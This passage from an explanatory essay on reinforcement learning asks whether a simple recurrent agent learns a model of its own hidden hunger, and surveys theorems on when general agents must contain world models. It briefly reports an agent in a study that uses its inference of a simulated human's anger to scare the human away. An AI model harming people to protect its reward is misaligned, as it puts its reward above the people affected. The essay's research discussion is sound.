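Even so, the rats had learned about the lever during their own lives, when they had no use for salt, and could use that knowledge once their needs changed. M1, by contrast, can't store a new association like this while its weights are fixed, because the estimate is its only memory. If a new symbol replaced the digit for prey, M1 would have to learn from further reward what eating that object does.

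In a comment on Byrnes's earlier post *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that evolution had installed a simple goal of seeking salt. Evolution selected for reproductive success, which rats have no concept of, and they acquired complicated machinery that happened to serve it. M1 is much simpler, but the same caution applies. It was rewarded for survival and learned Q-values that depend on its condition, but these need not represent survival as a goal.

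### When the need is someone else's

The theoretical argument for tracking hunger applies whenever the best action depends on the hunger, even if it isn't the agent's own. An agent might therefore learn to track another being's needs if they affected its reward.

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested this with an agent that earns reward by collecting apples near a simulated human. If the agent takes too many, the human becomes angry and starts taking them back. The agent can prevent this with an electric fence, but the fence reduces its reward at every step it is on, so the agent should switch it on only just before the human gets angry.

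After training the agent, Wichers fitted a probe to predict from its internal activity whether the human was content, using only 50 labelled examples. The probe scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. A network trained on the image of the environment with the same number of labels scored 0.80. For agents that lost nothing when the human took apples, the probe scored 0.79, about the same as the 0.78 from the image. The agent's activity was therefore more informative than the image about the human's anger only when that anger affected the agent's reward.

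M1 faces a slightly different problem. The agent sees the human and the collected apples in every image, so it has less need to remember the past. The human's condition is easier to read from the agent's activity using only a few labels, but this doesn't show that the agent tracks something it can't see.

A follow-up project by a team of four, including the original study's author, found a much smaller advantage. In its version of the apple task, a network built on the agent's own layers scored 0.91, against 0.89 for a network trained on images. The team then moved to VizDoom, a three-dimensional environment based on the game *Doom*, where the task was to determine whether a simulated human was attacking the agent or another character. Both methods scored 0.82, and the team stopped the work. One member later suggested that the human's preference can be too easy to learn from the images in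 some environments and too hard for the agent to learn in others. The VizDoom result shows only that using the agent's network gave no advantage, and the agent may still have represented the human's target.

An agent can also track a need without serving it. The agent in the apple task used what it had learned to scare the human away. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), some agents could observe a partner's internal state, and others had their own state coupled to it, so the partner's distress affected their own condition. Agents could also learn to infer a partner's hidden state from its outward signs of emotion, by reversing the process that produced such signs in themselves. But agents helped only when their own state was coupled to their partner's.

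### Functions that nobody asked for

Cho and colleagues end by warning that their method may give a network unwanted functions that no one specified, which raises concerns about safety and privacy.

The experiment with M1 shows why it is hard to protect privacy by withholding data. M1 learned from reward to infer its hunger even though hunger was no longer in its input. A designer might similarly withhold people's health records from a network that recommends products. If purchases reveal something about health, and health affects which recommendations earn reward, the network can still learn to infer people's health.

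A network could track an unobserved variable without anyone noticing. Cho and colleagues knew which two numbers to examine and could read true hunger from the simulation. In a larger network, an auditor would have to search the recurrent state with a probe. Fitting that probe would normally require the variable's true values for at least some people, and the designer had meant to leave those data out.

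## From a tracked variable to a world model

Suppose M1 estimates hunger at 0.50. To keep the estimate accurate after its next action, M1 needs a rule that adds 0.05 for a rest and 0.15 for a run. To compare the results of two rests and two runs before acting, it would have to apply that rule to actions it has not taken, and also predict which objects will turn up and whether it will survive them. An estimate of the current state, a rule for updating it and a model that can be run forward to compare actions are therefore three different things, and researchers have called all three a "world model".

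### Definitions of a world model

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It defines a world model as a "compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world" under limited computing resources, or a compact approximation of how the world changes. The paper traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and test actions on those models before acting.

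According to the same paper, researchers use "world model" in two overlapping senses. Some mean a representation of the present, including things the agent can't observe. Others mean a system that generates possible futures, and they judge it by how accurate those futures are. The Shanghai team gives priority to understanding the present and treats prediction as a way to test and refine that understanding.

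A narrower definition comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as any approximation $\hat P$ of the environment's transition rule with a bounded error:

$$\bigl|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

They explicitly exclude representations of the state alone, which matters for recurrent agents. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes a network's learned summary of its history as an approximation to the belief. Under the narrower definition, even a perfect belief is not a world model, because it describes the current state but not how it changes.

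The narrower definition is more useful here because an experimenter can check it against the simulation's rules. M1's two numbers do not meet it by themselves, but the part of M1 that produces them might.

### The recurrent part as a rule for the body

The simulation computes the animal's next condition from its present condition, the object in view and the action. M1's recurrent part updates its estimate from the corresponding inputs. Write $b_t$ for true hunger and sickness, $o_t$ for the object and, as before, $c_t$ for the four numbers from the picture and $e_t$ for the estimate. Then

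$$b_{t+1} = g(b_t, o_t, a_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = f(e_t, c_t, a_t)$$

The two functions have the same form. If $f$ were exactly right, it would be a copy of $g$, the rule for how hunger and sickness change.

The 200 test episodes already give some evidence about $f$. Because M1 receives no hunger reading after the first step, its estimate at step 30 comes from applying $f$ 29 times to the starting value, without outside correction. The high correlations therefore reflect how accurate the rule remains over whole episodes, given the real pictures and actions. This evidence is limited because a cruder rule that ignores running might produce correlations almost as high.

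B1 receives the true values and lives slightly longer than M1, although no part of B1 computes how those values change. M1 had to learn an update rule because it doesn't receive its hunger as an input.

However, the rule covers only the body. The simulation also draws the next object at random, with probabilities that depend on the current object and the action. The next object is prey with probability 0.13 if the animal eats the prey in front of it and 0.26 if it leaves the prey alone. When nothing is in view, a predator appears with probability 0.35 after a rest and 0.25 after a run. M1 has no output for these probabilities or for the risk of death. They can influence its choices only through the Q-values, which combine them with everything else that affects survival.

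Cho and colleagues similarly contrast M1 with an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber built in 2018 and named "world model". That agent's recurrent part learned separately, under supervision, to predict the next encoded image. M1's recurrent part had no such training and predicts no images.

M1 also cannot plan with $f$. It applies $f$ once per step, to the action the agent has just taken, and the final network then computes the three Q-values in a single pass. M1 therefore cannot apply $f$ to an action it is only considering. By contrast, the Sokoban agents described earlier had plans in their recurrent states, and editing those plans changed what the agents did.

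An experimenter, however, could easily run $f$ ahead by feeding it imaginary pictures and actions. So the rule can be used for prediction even though M1 doesn't use it that way.

### Comparing the learned rule with the true one

The direct test is to give the recurrent part every combination of object, action and condition, then compare the results with the simulation's rules. Each entry below gives the change in hunger, followed by the change in sickness.

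| Object in view | Stay | Eat | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.05, +0.05 | +0.15, +0.10 |
| Predator | +0.05, −0.05 | reset to 0, +0.05 | +0.15, +0.10 |
| Prey | +0.05, −0.05 | reset to 0, +0.05 | +0.15, +0.10 |
| Rotten food | +0.05, −0.05 | reset to 0, +0.25 | +0.15, +0.10 |

Hunger and sickness each have 20 levels below the fatal 1.0, so a living animal can be in any of 400 conditions. With 12 combinations of object and action, that makes 4,800 cases. The experimenter should repeat each case with many handwritten examples of the digit, since a misread picture would also produce a wrong update.

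Rare cases are the most informative. Eating a predator kills the animal with probability 0.7, but if the animal survives, its hunger returns to 0. A trained agent has little reason to try this, and most of its random attempts during training would have ended in death, so the recurrent part has had few chances to learn the effect on hunger. Trying to eat when nothing is in view is another good case. It adds 0.05 to hunger, but a recurrent part that treated every attempt to eat as a meal would reset its estimate of hunger to 0. If M1 rarely tried to eat with nothing in view, this mistake would hardly show in its ordinary episodes.

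High levels of hunger and sickness need more care because M1 may use different units above 0.5. If the experimenter typed in 0.80, that number might stand for a different level in M1. Starting an animal at a hunger of 0.50 and having it run twice is safer. The experimenter first records M1's output for each true condition, reaching the condition by several routes. The rule is correct if it then turns the output for the old condition into the output for the new one.

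The result should include two averages. One weights each case by how often M1 meets it, and would help explain how long M1 lives. The other weights all 4,800 cases equally, and measures how useful $f$ would be for predicting an animal with different habits. A large gap between the two would mean that M1 had learned the rules only for the cases it usually meets.

### Value equivalence

The recurrent part can be tested directly because it outputs the body's next condition. What M1 has learned about the next object and what B1 has learned about changes in hunger must be inferred from their Q-values. But quite different environments can have the same Q-values, a problem known as value equivalence.

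*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which only the exit earns a reward. A cell $d$ steps from the exit has the value $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left door leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, and both rooms are three steps from the exit. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, each room is worth 0.73. Swapping the rooms would leave every Q-value at the fork unchanged. The agent could still take the shortest route out, but nobody could tell from its Q-values which room was behind which door.

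Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose an animal can expect 10 more steps of life if it meets a predator next, 20 if it meets nothing and 30 if it meets prey. The average is 20 whether predators and prey each turn up half the time or nothing ever turns up, so a single Q-value is the same for a dangerous world with plenty of food as for an empty one.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, whatever the reward is, the Q-values for that reward alone may not be enough to recover an environment's transition rules. For any number of states from four upwards, they construct environments whose rules cannot be recovered even from the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor.

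A second reward can help, because an agent that also learned to meet as much prey as possible would have different Q-values for that goal in the two worlds. Several recent theorems build on this idea and show that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works.

### Agents that are good at many goals

The theorems have a well-known predecessor. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this result shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it needs no knowledge of the system.

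Their own theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals as inputs. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the length of that sequence. The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The environment must be fully observed and have a finite number of states, with rules that don't change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other.

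In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the experimenter wants to infer the probability that a predator appears after a rest with nothing in view, which is 0.35, leaving aside the animal's body for now. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Over the next 20 such rests, a predator must appear either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these. The better bet is "more than 6" when $k$ is 6, with a probability of 58 per cent, and "at most 7" when $k$ is 7, with a probability of 60 per cent. An agent that always picks the better bet therefore switches between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, from which the experimenter can infer a probability of about 7 in 20.

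This method needs only the agent's choices, not its internal activity. Richens and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate satisfies

$$\bigl|\hat P - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.35, the agent performs within 10 per cent of the best possible, and its goals have a depth of 201, the error is at most 0.05. With goals ten times as deep, it is at most 0.016, so longer goals require a more accurate model. The researchers prove that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is competent only at goals concerning the next state.

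They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the depth $n$ of the goals the agents could handle increased.

M1 violates several of the theorem's assumptions. It takes no goal as input, so nobody can offer it a bet. It can't observe its hunger, and it can die, after which it can't reach any other state. Death also makes the method of repeated trials impractical, since an animal that stays in front of a predator ten times has about one chance in 10,000 of surviving. Richens and colleagues leave partial observability an open question. They also point out that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

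### What changes when part of the state is hidden

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The agent must now do more than half as well as the best possible, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin could reach half and would reveal nothing. For goals of depth $2n+1$, the bound becomes

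$$\bigl|\hat P - P\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

In the example above, with depth 201, the largest possible error rises from 0.05 to about 0.08.

The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to true states and there is no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the required state and take the required action as often as needed, without knowing it has done so. Only the initial bet requires knowledge. To bet well every time, the agent must have the right probabilities, wherever it got them.

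Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, the theorem would fail, since an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because random wandering would no longer be an optimal strategy.

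Both points matter for M1. A goal of the required kind might be "reach a hunger of exactly 0.40, run, and meet prey at most three times in ten". Only the experimenter could judge whether M1 had achieved it. Goals about what M1 can see, such as meeting prey twice in a row, would reveal little about hunger, because hunger has no effect on which object comes next. Hunger affects such goals only because a starving animal may die before achieving them.

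Nayebi concludes that competence under partial observability does not reveal the hidden transition rules, since different hidden rules can produce the same observable behaviour on all goals up to a given depth. This is compatible with Cifuentes's seemingly opposite result because Nayebi's tests concern future observations, while Cifuentes's goals concern true states. Nayebi's setting is more realistic for an agent that has to learn from its own experience. In that setting, competence guarantees a memory that keeps the necessary distinctions, but not a model of the hidden variables.

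Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master. In the version for fully observed environments, each goal offers just two sequences to choose between, such as one rest followed by a predator or several rests in a row without one. If the probability of a predator is 0.35, two rests without a predator are more likely (42 per cent) than one rest followed by a predator, but three rests without one are less likely (27 per cent). These two choices are enough to place the probability between 0.32 and 0.38.

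*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) treats memory and world models as separate questions. In its setting, a hidden condition stays fixed throughout an episode and affects how the environment works. For example, a maze's floor might be slippery on some days. Suppose two such conditions require different actions at the same visible state, and the wrong action reduces return by 10 units. If the agent always reaches that state, loses at most 1 unit overall and discounts future reward very little, the distributions of its memory under the two conditions must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

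A single goal can be enough for this result, so it is closer to M1 than the others are, although hunger changes during an episode and a slippery floor does not. But it shows only that the agent's memory must distinguish the conditions. To recover the transition rules from memory, Yamin and colleagues need additional goals to probe what happens one step ahead, and they must assume that the memory has enough information to predict the values of those goals.

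### Recovering the rules from Q-values

Letcher and colleagues study agents that learn Q-values for several goals, so their work is the closest to deep Q-learning. Their method, P-learning, reverses the usual Q-value update by keeping the Q-values fixed and adjusting a model of the environment until the two agree.

For each state $s'$ that might come next and each goal $g$, let $M_g(s')$ be the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of continuing from it. The Q-value is then an average over the possible next states:

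$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_g(s')$$

Every goal adds one equation for the same unknown probabilities. In the example with a predator, nothing or prey, the survival goal gives $10p_1 + 20p_2 + 30p_3 = 20$. Suppose the agent has a second goal, for which the three outcomes are worth 4, 4 and 10 and the Q-value is 7. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the second equation gives $p_3 = 0.5$. The first then gives $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0$, which rules out the case where nothing is there.

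The number of goals needed depends on how random the outcomes of actions are. If each action has only one possible outcome, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because the goal only has to give each state a different value. If there is no limit on the randomness, the general guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. If each action has at most $N$ possible outcomes and the experimenter knows what they are, $N-1$ goals are enough for almost every reward function.

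Letcher and colleagues tested this in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They extracted a model from each trained agent, used that model to plan for two goals the agent had never trained on, and compared the resulting return with the best possible one.

| Variant | What an action does | Goals required by the theory | Goals used | Result on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
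| Deterministic | Moves the agent one cell as chosen | 1 | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes as chosen half the time, and a quarter of the time to each side | 4 | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As in the deterministic variant, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 68 | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers simplified the problem for two of these results. In the deterministic variant, they added random noise to the rewards so that no two cells would have the same value, which removes the ambiguity of the red and blue rooms. In the windy variant, they restricted the model to staying in place or moving to a neighbouring cell, which left five possible outcomes instead of 68. The teleporting variant had neither simplification and still needed far fewer goals than the theory requires.

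They also extracted a model from agents controlling Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. These agents trained on only four goals, each a fingertip position. Their Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was just 0.00012. Plans made with the model were close to optimal even when the goal was a particular joint speed, which no training goal had involved.

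The low error may be partly due to the extraction method. Where the Q-values don't determine the answer, the basic form of P-learning keeps its initial guess. For Reacher, the initial guess was that almost nothing changes, which is a good guess for an arm that moves only slightly at each step. But a model in which nothing changes is useless for planning, so the successful plans must have depended on information from the Q-values.

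Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns also had more accurate world models (rank correlation 0.98). This doesn't show that the better models caused the higher returns, because a larger network may learn more accurate Q-values, which would improve both.

Letcher and colleagues state that their work does not cover partially observable environments, so it does not apply to M1. It would apply to B1, which sees everything, if B1 had more goals. Whatever the animal's condition, an action has at most five possible outcomes, since either one of the four objects comes next or the animal dies. If the experimenter knows the possible outcomes, four suitable rewards should therefore be enough to determine the rules from exact Q-values, but B1 has only one reward.

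For the body alone, one reward might in principle be enough, because hunger and sickness change by fixed amounts. If the experimenter supplied the probabilities of the next object and of death, each Q-value would depend on only one unknown, the animal's next condition. But the values of 400 conditions would have to fit within a range of roughly 40 steps of life, so they would lie about 0.1 steps apart on average. Recovery can fail once errors in the Q-values reach half the smallest gap between values, as Letcher and colleagues prove, and few deep Q-networks are precise enough to keep their errors below that.

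No existing theorem, then, implies that an agent like M1 must have learned a world model, but this is not evidence against M1 having learned part of one. The theorems identify agents that must contain a model however their designers built them. A simpler reason to expect a model in M1 is that its designers gave it a component with the right inputs and outputs, and accurate updates helped it survive.

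### Whether M1 has a world model

The best argument for calling the network a world model is that its recurrent part takes a condition, an object and an action and returns the next condition, as a transition rule does. M1 learned the amounts from reward, and the rule apparently stays accurate over dozens of steps without correction. If the rule also passed the test on all 4,800 cases, it would meet the definition of Richens and colleagues for the two variables it covers. The network also fits the broader sense in the Shanghai definition, since the agent infers something it can't observe from what it has seen and done.

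But a car's odometer also updates a number by a fixed rule, and few people would say that it contains a model of the world. M1 learned its rule, unlike an odometer, but that doesn't change what the rule covers. It leaves out the objects, which are half of what determines whether the animal lives. The rule can't generate a future by itself, because someone has to supply the next picture at every step. M1 also doesn't use the rule to compare actions, which is the purpose Craik had in mind for a model.

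M1 is most accurately described as having an estimate of its body's condition and a learned model of how that condition changes. "World model" suggests much more, and applying the term to the two-number estimate confuses the estimate with the rule that updates it.

An experimenter could test how useful the learned rule is by using it to plan for a different goal, such as bringing sickness down to 0 as quickly as possible. The experimenter would supply the true probabilities of the next object and of death, use M1's recurrent part to predict the body's state, and search ahead for the best actions. If the resulting plans worked nearly as well as plans based on the true rules, the recurrent part would be a good enough model of the body to plan for a goal that M1 was never trained for.
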